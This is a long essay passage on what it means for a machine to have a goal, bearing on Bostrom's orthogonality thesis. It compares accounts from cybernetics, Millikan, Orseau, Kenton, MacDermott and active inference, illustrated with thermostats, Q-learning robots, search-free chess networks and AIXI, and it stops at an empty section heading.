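In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow based their account on how machines correct errors. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, so they defined a narrower class, teleological behaviour, in which the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does.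 Engineers call this kind of control negative feedback.

A torpedo that seeks its target counts as having a goal. A clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition. A gun does not either. Its owner may use it for a purpose, but that purpose is not part of how the gun works, and the owner can also fire it at random. A snake's strike at a frog is an awkward case. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed it as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it on the way.

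Stuart Armstrong's working definition in *General purpose intelligence* is based on results instead. An agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so if it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The two definitions often agree, but a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley meets Armstrong's definition and fails the older one, because it supplies none of the energy for its own movement.

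A system can also have a goal and be bad at achieving it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots, corrects too hard, and swings further each time until it misses. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. On the feedback account, both the machine and the patient have a goal, although neither reaches it. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer that account.

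A thermostat passes both tests. The room ends up near 20 degrees whether it started at 5 or at 15, and the difference between the reading and the setting controls the heater.

### Goals as selected functions

Another possibility is that a machine's goal depends on its history. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* defines the proper function of a type of thing, roughly, as what things of that type have done that explains why there continue to be more of them. People blink when anything comes too close to an eye. Most blinks achieve nothing, but the reflex spread because a few of them kept something out of the eye, so its function is to keep things out of the eye. Millikan also uses this definition to explain how a thing can have a function it cannot perform, for example because it formed under bad conditions.

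A particular state of a system can get a function in the same way. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism that matches its colour to the surroundings, so its current shade of green has the function of hiding the animal where it is now, even if no chameleon has ever been exactly that shade before. Similarly, manufacturers keep making thermostats because thermostats hold rooms at the temperature people set, so a thermostat set to 20 degrees has the function of holding its room at 20. It still has that function if a wire comes loose.

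The appeal to history also works for Filan's liver, since livers spread because of what they did to the blood, and none spread by increasing a bank balance. But bottle caps and hammers also have functions, and it would be odd to say that a hammer has goals, so having a function is not enough. Millikan's account of desires requires a representation whose function is to guide other mechanisms to bring about what it represents. A hammer has no such representation, though a thermostat's dial might be one.

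The account extends to machines that learn. The two-line robot's lines survived training because they brought in reward, so their function is to get the kitchen or the hall clean, or perhaps to trigger the reward signal. Cleaning and the reward signal always went together during training, so we can't tell from the training history alone which of them mattered.

A stranger consequence is that two physically identical machines could differ in whether they have a goal. A thermostat assembled by accident in a scrapyard would have no function, even if it controlled a room's temperature as well as one from a factory. This is acceptable if the aim is to explain why thermostats exist, but it is hard to see why the difference should matter to someone who wants to know what a powerful machine will do next.

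### Goals as shorter descriptions

Another answer is Yudkowsky's test that a claimed preference must shorten the description of events. *Measuring Optimization Power* compares the claim to a business that has to cover its costs. Some of the evidence is needed to support the assumption that there is an optimiser at all, some to work out its target and some to work out how powerful it is. The assumption is worth making only if it then predicts more evidence than these steps used up.

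Orseau and colleagues turned a similar idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that gives its output for each input, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. They start with even odds that a system is a device or an agent, then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to find how likely the system is to be an agent. Among devices and among agents, shorter descriptions can get higher starting probabilities.

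They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent description, the triangle could be heading for any of the balloons. In the device description, it could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than a hundred million times as probable as the agent description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. That ratio was even higher when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

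Which description fits better depends on the kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then changed course and went to another. The agent description fitted much better when the calculation allowed an agent to change goals, but the device description fitted better when each agent had to keep one goal throughout.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is subjective in this way. They also found that the comparison can need adjusting by hand. If the calculation penalises devices for slow computation but doesn't penalise agents for the computation they use in planning, nearly everything may look like an agent. They suggest giving goals a lower starting probability to compensate.

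If we compare how simply a system can be described as a device and as an agent, a thermostat is a borderline case, as Dennett thought. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes a device, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes an agent, but neither is noticeably simpler. This may be the most natural answer about thermostats, but it depends on the thermostat doing so little. AlphaGo's policy network has a goal on this account, without needing any inner state that resembles a desire.

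### Goals as sensitivity to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems for the shorter-description account. First, a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice already has a very short description, so there is nothing to compress. Second, the account uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it can't distinguish having a goal from serving one by accident, as a rock does when it happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

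"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7 if it heads right, and 0.3 if it heads left. The experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse starts heading left, this is evidence that it was going right because of the cheese. A rock in a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

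A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They draw the same conclusion about most trained systems. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer learns, so it would carry on as before.

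This matters for Bostrom's suggestion because a machine that adapts to a change in what its actions do has to register the change somehow, and a state that registers it will probably pass the evidence test for beliefs. A machine with nothing like a belief could still belong to a larger system that adapts, but its engineers or its training would be doing the adapting, so its goal would come partly from outside the machine.

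MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, later criticised the method for requiring someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, such as the rule that determines where the cheese is. The same situation can be drawn with or without these labels, and the method finds an agent only when they are included. The method also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas Dennett's idea of usefulness for prediction allows degrees.

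Their alternative is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it is pursuing a given utility function than by guessing at random:

MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the option the system takes, s is what it can observe and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. π* is a model of its behaviour. For each level of success possible under the utility function, the observer takes the most random policy that achieves it, and then chooses the policy that best predicts the system's behaviour. She therefore assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how good it is at pursuing it.

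For example, suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average score, using natural logarithms, is −0.50. Random guessing between the two directions scores −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling the utilities does not change the MEG. If the mouse cannot affect whether it gets cheese, the MEG is zero.

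We can apply the same formula to a thermostat. Suppose that switching the heater on warms the room and switching it off lets the room cool, and that the utility function gives 1 for moving the temperature towards 20 degrees and −1 for moving it away. The thermostat always makes the right choice, so its MEG is the maximum, 0.69 per decision. If we score the same thermostat against a target of 25 degrees, and a third of the readings fall between 20 and 25, it makes the wrong choice a third of the time and its MEG drops to 0.06. On this measure, the thermostat clearly has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees.

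MacDermott and colleagues also found that MEG fell when a goal became easier in a small simulated world. An agent scored 37.8 when it aimed for one particular square, but only 21.4 when it could aim for either of two. More policies would do well at the easier goal, so success was weaker evidence of a goal. This resembles Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, in which hitting a narrower target counts as more bits.

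### Made-up goals

Any account of when a machine has a goal has to deal with a robot that drives into a wall every evening. We can make up a utility function for it that assigns 1 to exactly what the robot does. If such a function were enough for a goal, every machine would have one, and Bostrom's claim that his imagined system could have any goal would have to be true. But the claim would be worthless, because nobody could use it to predict what the system will do.

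| Account | Does a thermostat have a goal? | Does a made-up goal count? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar outcomes (*General purpose intelligence*) | Yes | Yes, if the observer can choose what counts as similar |
| Correction of errors (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Selected function (Millikan) | It has a function, at least | No |
| Shorter description (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | No |
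| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Only together with its designers | No |
| Prediction from a utility function (MacDermott and colleagues) | Yes | Only if the utility function can refer to the system's own actions |

The accounts that exclude made-up goals do so for different reasons. One example of such a goal is a utility function invented afterwards to fit a robot that drives forwards. No signal from this goal corrects the robot's steering, and the goal played no part in why the robot exists. Writing down the function takes as many words as writing down the behaviour, so it doesn't give a shorter description. The robot would also keep driving forwards if doing so began to have different effects.

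MEG is more vulnerable because, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for its own actions if the set of utility functions is flexible enough. They avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of the world. This works, but someone has to choose the variables, and an observer who leaves out the ones the system is optimising will get a misleadingly low score. They therefore don't treat a low score as evidence that a system has no goal.

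Even with invented utility functions ruled out, the same behaviour can come from different combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. A mouse that always reaches the cheese might want the cheese and choose well, or it might want to avoid the cheese and choose as badly as possible. MEG does not distinguish these cases, because a policy that is perfectly wrong for a utility function scores as high as one that is perfectly right. If someone swaps the thermostat's connections, so that "on" turns the heater off and "off" turns it on, the thermostat will always move the temperature away from 20 degrees and still score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such cases a minus sign, which would correctly mark the change. But the sign records only whether a system does better or worse than chance, so it cannot show that a mouse that reaches the cheese wanted to.

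Moving the cheese doesn't help either, because both mice would follow it. Description length favours the competent mouse only slightly, if at all, because the other description needs a "not" in the goal and another in the way the mouse chooses. Selection history is more useful, since the mice that ate are the ones that left descendants. Looking inside the mice might also be more useful, if one of them had a state that passed the tests for a desire. The difference would matter a great deal if someone repaired the incompetent mouse's planning, because it would then run away from the cheese.

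Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples against MEG are weak. In one, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other way of looking for it. MEG is zero there, which is sensible if it measures evidence, because nothing the mouse does could show whether it wants cheese.

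Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to describe a goal is much harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may or may not be willing to wait until tomorrow to eat. In their example with two mice in the maze, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. Rajcic and Søgaard note that looking inside a system does not remove the difficulty, because a researcher still has to say which of several similar goals an internal state represents.

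These examples show that the question "what is its goal?" has no single answer until someone says which outcomes to compare. Some answers are still better than others. Once an observer has specified the outcomes and the options, a goal of 20 degrees fits the thermostat's behaviour much better than a goal of 25, and she can check this by experiment.

The difficulty is more serious for *final* goals, the subject of Bostrom's thesis. Suppose a thermostat affects its owner's comfort only by changing the air temperature. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in such a case, a system must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate step as towards the later result. A machine that heated the room only to make its owner comfortable could therefore look exactly like one that heated it as an end in itself. An observer could tell the two apart by breaking the link between warmth and comfort,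 for instance by giving the owner a fever so that she is comfortable only in a cooler room. A machine that aimed at her comfort would have to find out about the fever and change what it did, which would require something like a belief about her.

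## Optimisers without separate beliefs and desires

Several real and imagined systems come close to Bostrom's idea of an optimiser with no clear analogues of belief and desire. A heating controller, natural selection and a chess program that never looks ahead all push reliably towards some outcome, but none combines a general store of facts with a separate store of aims.

We can learn a lot about how such a system is built from how hard it is to give it a new target. In the changed-reward test, we change how good some outcome is but leave every fact about the world as it was. A system passes if its behaviour fits the new ranking at once, without relearning. The calculating cleaning robot passes, and the two-line robot fails.

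### Feedback controllers

A feedback controller takes a measurement, subtracts it from a set point, acts on the difference, and measures again. For example, an electric heater might supply 400 watts for each degree a room is below 20 degrees. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, and the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. The room will settle at 17 degrees, where the heater supplies 3 × 400 = 1,200 watts and the room loses 12 × 100 = 1,200 watts.

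Engineers usually correct this shortfall by adding a running total of past errors to the calculation. While the room is below 20 degrees, the total grows and the heater supplies more heat. The room then settles at 20 degrees, and the total keeps the heater at 1,500 watts.

That total is the nearest thing in the controller to a belief. It rises on a colder night, so it responds to evidence. But it records only how much heat will hold this room at 20 degrees tonight. Holding the room at 18 degrees would take 1,300 watts, which the controller can't calculate in advance. It finds the new figure by letting the room cool and adding up errors in the other direction. Even so, the owner can change the target just by turning the dial, and the controller immediately starts moving the room towards 18 degrees.

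The weakness of this design is that it has to wait for something to go wrong. Colin Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, a short note on theories of the brain, quotes the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who called control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". An animal with a lion approaching doesn't have time for several rounds of correction. Klein also notes that the less detailed the error signal is, the more rounds are needed. A parent who offers a fussy toddler one food after another and hears only "no" may eventually find something acceptable, but only after a long time. A heating controller could warm the house before a cold night if it had a weather forecast and a model of the house, but these would be much more like beliefs.

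### Natural selection and evolutionary algorithms

Natural selection starts with a population whose members differ in ways that their offspring inherit. Members reproduce with small copying errors, some leave more offspring than others, and the cycle repeats. Suppose 1% of the bacteria in a population carry a mutation that gives them 5% more descendants per generation than the rest. After 100 generations, their numbers relative to the rest will have grown by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, and they will make up 57% of the population. This can happen without any bacterium representing reproduction as good.

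Natural selection accumulates information about the world in the form of instructions. Snowshoe hares turn white in winter because white hares survived better in past snowy winters. Their genes therefore carry some information about snow, but a hare can use that information only to grow a white coat, and the hare turns white even in a winter with no snow.

In natural selection, the environment sets the target by determining which organisms reproduce. If winters become snowless, brown hares start to leave more offspring than white ones, and the population slowly becomes browner. A dog breeder can change the target deliberately by choosing which dogs have puppies, but changing the breed still takes many generations.

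In an evolutionary algorithm, a programmer replaces the surroundings with a fitness function, which scores each candidate. For the board of 20 switches, the function could count the switches that are on. The program might start with 100 random settings, keep the best 20, and refill the population with copies in which each switch has a small chance of flipping. After enough rounds, nearly every setting in the population will have nearly every switch on.

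The programmer can then quickly replace the fitness function with one that counts the switches that are off. The population now scores much worse than a random one and has to go through many more rounds. The search procedure passes the changed-reward test because it selects for the new target from the next round, but the settings it has already produced fail the test.

### Gradient descent

Developers train most modern neural networks by gradient descent. A network's outputs depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss function measures how bad those outputs are on a set of examples. At each step, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

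Suppose, for example, that a model with one parameter, w, has to predict how much electricity a heater uses, and a meter shows 6 units after 2 hours. If w is the model's rate per hour, its prediction is 2w and the loss can be (2w − 6)². The slope of this loss is 4(2w − 6), which is −24 when w is 0. If each step moves w downhill by 0.05 times the size of the slope, w goes from 0 to 1.2 and then to 1.92, and the loss falls from 36 to 12.96 and then to 4.67. Further steps bring w very close to 3, the correct rate.

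The training program uses only the slope of the loss at the current value of w, so nothing in the process works as a belief about the best value. The process can still produce a system with something like beliefs, because the finished parameter is a fact about the heater that someone could use to cut an electricity bill or to waste as much power as possible. If the loss function had scored a robot's actions instead, the parameters might have recorded only what to do in each situation.

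To change the target, the developer replaces the loss function and trains the network further.

### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an hour's typed conversation by looking up every reply. Its makers list all possible conversations of that length and keep the ones in which one side always answers sensibly. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

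Nothing in this machine functions as a belief. If a million stored conversations mention the capital of France, each has its own copy of the answer, and no copy affects another. Nothing in the machine represents a target either. The makers could have used the same procedure to build a machine that sells insurance, by keeping only the conversations in which it persuades the judge to buy some. To turn one machine into the other, they would have to replace most of the table.

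Block concluded that the machine would not be intelligent, however good its answers were, because intelligence depends on the processes that produce behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processes.

The example matters for Bostrom because his thesis is about what is logically possible. If good enough performance counts as intelligence, a sufficiently large table would be an intelligent system with no beliefs or desires and whatever target its makers chose. If Block is right that performance isn't enough, the table doesn't support Bostrom's thesis. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which does not clearly settle the matter. The table could print an excellent plan, but the machine would have done no planning,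 and all the skill would have gone into filling the table.

The table is nearly useless as a guide to what anyone could build. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) announces a paper titled "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". A machine passes the Turing test if judges can't distinguish its conversation from a person's. Even if the judge chose from only 1,000 remarks each minute, the table would have to cover 1,000⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰, possible series of remarks for an hour's conversation, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system therefore has to apply what it has stored to situations that its makers never listed.

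### Reinforcement learning without a world model

Q-learning is a well-known form of reinforcement learning, or training on rewards, that does not use a world model. It stores a number, Q, for each action in each situation, as an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it updates the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

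Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the situation the action led to. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value stored for any action in the new situation. The discount γ reduces the value of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how far the stored value moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose two corridors lead from a cleaning robot's dock. The left one goes to the kitchen and the right one to the hall, and both rooms are always open. Cleaning the kitchen brings a reward of 3, cleaning the hall brings 1, and moving along a corridor brings nothing. All the stored values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

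On the first evening the robot tries the left corridor. The value of turning left stays at 0, because there is no reward on the way and the robot has no record of anything good in the kitchen. It then cleans the kitchen, and the value of doing so rises to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. On the second evening the value of turning left rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.675, and that of cleaning the kitchen to 2.25. After many evenings of trying both corridors, the values settle at 2.7 for turning left and 0.9 for turning right.

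Now the owner hires someone to clean the kitchen and sets the robot's reward there to 0. The corridors are the same as before. If the robot always chooses the higher value, it goes to the kitchen four more times:

| Evening after the change | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | Value of cleaning the kitchen | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 3.00 | Left |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 1.50 | Left |
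| 3 | 2.03 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Left |
| 4 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.38 | Left |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.19 | Right |

A higher learning rate shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Even with α at 1, the robot would make two wasted trips, because the change in reward affects the value of cleaning on the first trip and the value of turning left only on the second. A rate that high would also make the robot overreact to chance results.

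A planner would store the layout of the corridors separately from how much each room is worth. When the owner lowers the kitchen's worth from 3 to 0, the planner's next calculation gives 0 for turning left and 0.9 for turning right, so it goes to the hall that evening.

The Q-learner can't do this because each of its numbers combines facts about the environment with how much outcomes are worth. A value of 2.7 for turning left could come from a reward of 3 in a room that is always open, or from a reward of 6 in a room that is open half the time. Nobody can work out the reward or how often the room is open from the number alone. The number works partly as a belief and partly as a desire, like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

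### Chess without search

Storing a separate number for every position is impractical in chess, because nearly every game reaches new ones. A neural network can estimate values for new positions, and Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program could play using only these estimates.

Researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, searching through possible continuations. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the resulting program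 runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching through replies.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. In fast games on Lichess it reached an Elo rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. (A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76%.) Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish with its 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713. To explain the network's lower rating against programs, Ruoss and colleagues suggested that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and that programs may take more advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

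Other networks have since done better. The strongest version in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) has 191 million parameters and reached a rating of 2466 in a tournament where the network from 2024 was rated 2299. A version that picks a move from a single run of the network reached 2374 and used less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero won all five games against a person rated above 2100, again without search.

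The word "grandmaster" may still be too strong. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master", because apart from that five-game match, all the evidence from games against people comes from fast online play, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments. The ratings also depend on the test. *CHSM8* (2026) rated three networks from the 2024 project against Stockfish. The networks scored between 2403 and 2584, and the middle-sized one scored higher than the largest.

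Search still adds a great deal. *CHSM8* reports that another network gained about 310 points when it searched, but took 30 times as long per move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, on a different scale from Lichess's. "Without search" means only that the program around the network does not search; researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks.

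The network's knowledge is also narrower than a chess player's. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the 270-million-parameter network falls towards amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

Someone could give this program a few new targets without retraining it. If it played the move with the *lowest* predicted chance of winning, it would probably give its pieces away at once. But its predictions cover only the chance of winning, so they wouldn't help with a target such as keeping both knights until the end. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so the predictions don't even distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. In winning positions, the program sometimes switched from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues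 worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's best moves in such positions.

They also trained networks to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly, without estimating the chance of winning. Reversing the rule would not work well for these networks, because the move Stockfish is least likely to choose isn't necessarily the worst.

Miłosz and colleagues changed a network's target more thoroughly. They took a Leela network that had learned to imitate the results of a search and retrained it to win without searching. Each update compared the network's estimate of the position before a move with its estimate afterwards, much as Q-learning does. After about 2,000 steps, its score on puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. Training it on puzzles alone improved its puzzle score the most but lowered its playing strength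 by roughly 260 points. A planner given a new goal would keep its knowledge of the game, but this network lost some of its ability to win games as it got better at puzzles.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and researchers also use it to build artificial agents. In the theory's older form, a brain contains only predictions. When a prediction doesn't match sensory input, the brain can reduce the error by revising the prediction or by acting to make it true. The theory represents a preference as a strong prior expectation, one that the agent holds before it gets new evidence. For example, an animal predicts that its body is at 37 degrees and shivers until the prediction is true.

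Whether a prediction works more like a belief or more like a desire depends on its weight, which the theory calls precision. Suppose an animal predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees but senses 35. If the senses have nine times the weight of the prediction, the combined estimate is 35.2 degrees, and the animal has mostly learned that it is cold. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is 36.8. The prediction has hardly moved, and the remaining error drives the animal to warm itself up.

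Critics of this theory often start from the dark room problem. An agent that only wanted its predictions to come true could sit in a dark, silent room, predict darkness and silence, and always be right. Defenders answer that animals have optimistic predictions that resist revision, such as the prediction that their stomachs will be full, and that these would turn out false if the animal stayed in the room. Critics can reply that a prediction counts as optimistic only because it matches what the animal wants or needs.

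In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein argued that such solutions either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. The philosopher Andy Clark defended the theory in *Beyond desire?* (2019), where he accepted that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". He saw this as an advantage, since desires could then be webs of prior expectations, some of which bring about actions.

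Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, objected that one state can't be both a belief and a desire at the same time. A person reaching for a mug has to represent her hand as both by her side and on the mug. If the prediction that she is holding the mug gets enough weight to move her arm, her senses must get less, so she should be bad at noticing where her hand is. But people monitor their movements while making them, and correct them if something pushes the hand off course. Yon and colleagues also mention people with drug addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

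*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, summarises a later argument of Klein's about a related problem with learning. Suppose a person predicts that she will drink water when she is thirsty. To move her to act, the prediction must survive long periods of thirst without water, but it must change as soon as she learns that the tap water is contaminated. An exception for contaminated water would solve this case, but she would need an enormous number of such exceptions. If she had separate desires, she could stop wanting tap water and keep her other beliefs.

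A newer form of active inference avoids most of these difficulties. Junker and colleagues describe its three stores of information: what the agent is likely to observe in each state of the world, how its actions change that state, and which observations it prefers. The preferences are still represented as probabilities. The agent scores each course of action on risk, meaning how far the observations it predicts differ from the preferred ones, and on how much uncertainty would remain. It favours actions with low scores.

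Suppose an agent prefers to observe red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1. Going left would show it red 80% of the time, and going right would show it red 10% of the time. Measured by KL divergence, the risk is 0.04 for going left and 1.76 for going right, so the agent goes left. Its designer then swaps the two preferred probabilities and changes nothing else. The risks become 1.36 and 0, and the agent goes right on its next move, so it passes the changed-reward test.

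The 0.9 is therefore not a belief that red is likely. Junker and colleagues make the same point about an agent that can learn that everything around it is blue and still prefer red. They conclude that these preferences have all the functional characteristics of desires. A preferred probability differs slightly from a utility, though. After the swap, an action that always showed blue would have a risk of 0.11, slightly worse than one that showed blue nine times in ten.

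Some dispute that the preferences are desires. *Born to act* argues that a brain has no direct access to the outside world, so it can desire only its own internal goal states, which the theory can treat as predictions. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, hold that desires are predictions that the brain gives special priority. Neither description affects the test. If designers can change the preferred observations without changing what the agent has learned about the world, the agent has a separate part that functions as a desire.

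It matters how the agent updates its preferences. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations in which agents learned their preferences by counting what they observed, as they would learn a fact. They compare such an agent to a diner who picks dishes at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and orders it every night from then on. In a simulated world where obstacles were more common than the goal, the agents learned to seek out obstacles. They stored their preferences separately from their beliefs but learned both from the same evidence, so the separation made very little difference.

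The older form of active inference therefore removes separate desires but explains less as a result, while the newer form keeps them under a new name. If the older form were true of people, we would have the constitution that Bostrom called alien.

### Three places for a target

Where the target is located sometimes depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A fitness function or loss function is a replaceable part of the whole training set-up, but the organisms, settings or networks it produces need not contain such a part. In the table, the system is the population, the parameters or the stored replies, and whatever selects or adjusts them is outside it. A Q-learner or chess network also gets its target from outside during training, but afterwards it acts on values that combine the target with what it has learned.

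| Location of the target | Design | What does the work of belief | What must change to change the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own replaceable part | Feedback controller | The current reading, and perhaps a running total of errors | The set point |
| Its own replaceable part | Active inference, newer form | Stored probabilities of observations and of the effects of actions | The preferred observations |
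| Fused with what the system has learned | Q-learning | Stored values of actions | The reward, followed by relearning |
| Fused with what the system has learned | Chess network without search | Predicted chances of winning | The training data or reward, followed by retraining |
| Fused with what the system has learned | Active inference, older form | Predictions that give way to evidence | The stubborn predictions |
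| Outside the system | Natural selection | Inherited instructions that suited past surroundings | The surroundings, followed by many generations |
| Outside the system | Evolutionary algorithm | Usually nothing separate from the candidates themselves | The fitness function, followed by more rounds |
| Outside the system | Gradient descent | Nothing in the process, though the finished parameters may record facts | The loss function, followed by more training |
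| Outside the system | Lookup table | Nothing | Most of the stored replies |

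## How freely the target of an optimiser can be chosen

Bostrom's imagined system must be able to have more or less any final goal. This is easiest to show for a machine that stores its target as a separate part. Suppose such a machine predicts the outcomes of each available policy, scores them with a utility function U, and follows the policy with the highest expected score. If a programmer replaces U with another function, the prediction and comparison work as before, so the machine pursues the new target with the same skill.

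Armstrong wrote in *General purpose intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of such machines, provided the utility function is part of the program that chooses the actions. An observer can also write a function afterwards to fit a machine's behaviour, as with the robot that drives into the wall, but replacing that function would change only the description of the machine.

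### An ideal agent

The most general machine of this kind is AIXI, a mathematical model of a reward-maximising agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis about the world. It first gives each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so simpler environments count as more likely. It then adjusts the weights to fit what it observes, and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward.

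In a toy version with only two possible environments, the shortest programs for them might be 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which makes the first environment four times as likely, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The left lever gives an apple in the first environment, and the right lever gives a pear in the second. Otherwise the levers give nothing. If an apple is worth 1 and a pear 3, pulling left has an expected value of 0.8 and pulling right 0.6. If the designer raises the value of a pear to 5, pulling right is worth 1.0 and the agent switches levers, although the probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2.

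By definition, AIXI also gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence, though no computer could run AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the score as an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

Armstrong called AIXI the best agent in theory among those that maximise a reward signal. But AIXI's starting weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI may never learn to act optimally if these weights are badly chosen. The flaw is in its predictions, so a designer could still give it any reward.

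Rewards are a narrow way to specify goals. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. They proved that a best policy exists for any such function that is continuous, which roughly means that as a history unfolds, the part so far determines the utility of the whole more and more closely.

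In their example of a function that fails this condition, an agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never presses. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9 and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets 0, so no policy is best. Pressing at step 1,000 is worth 0.999, which is very nearly as good as possible.

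### Armstrong's arguments

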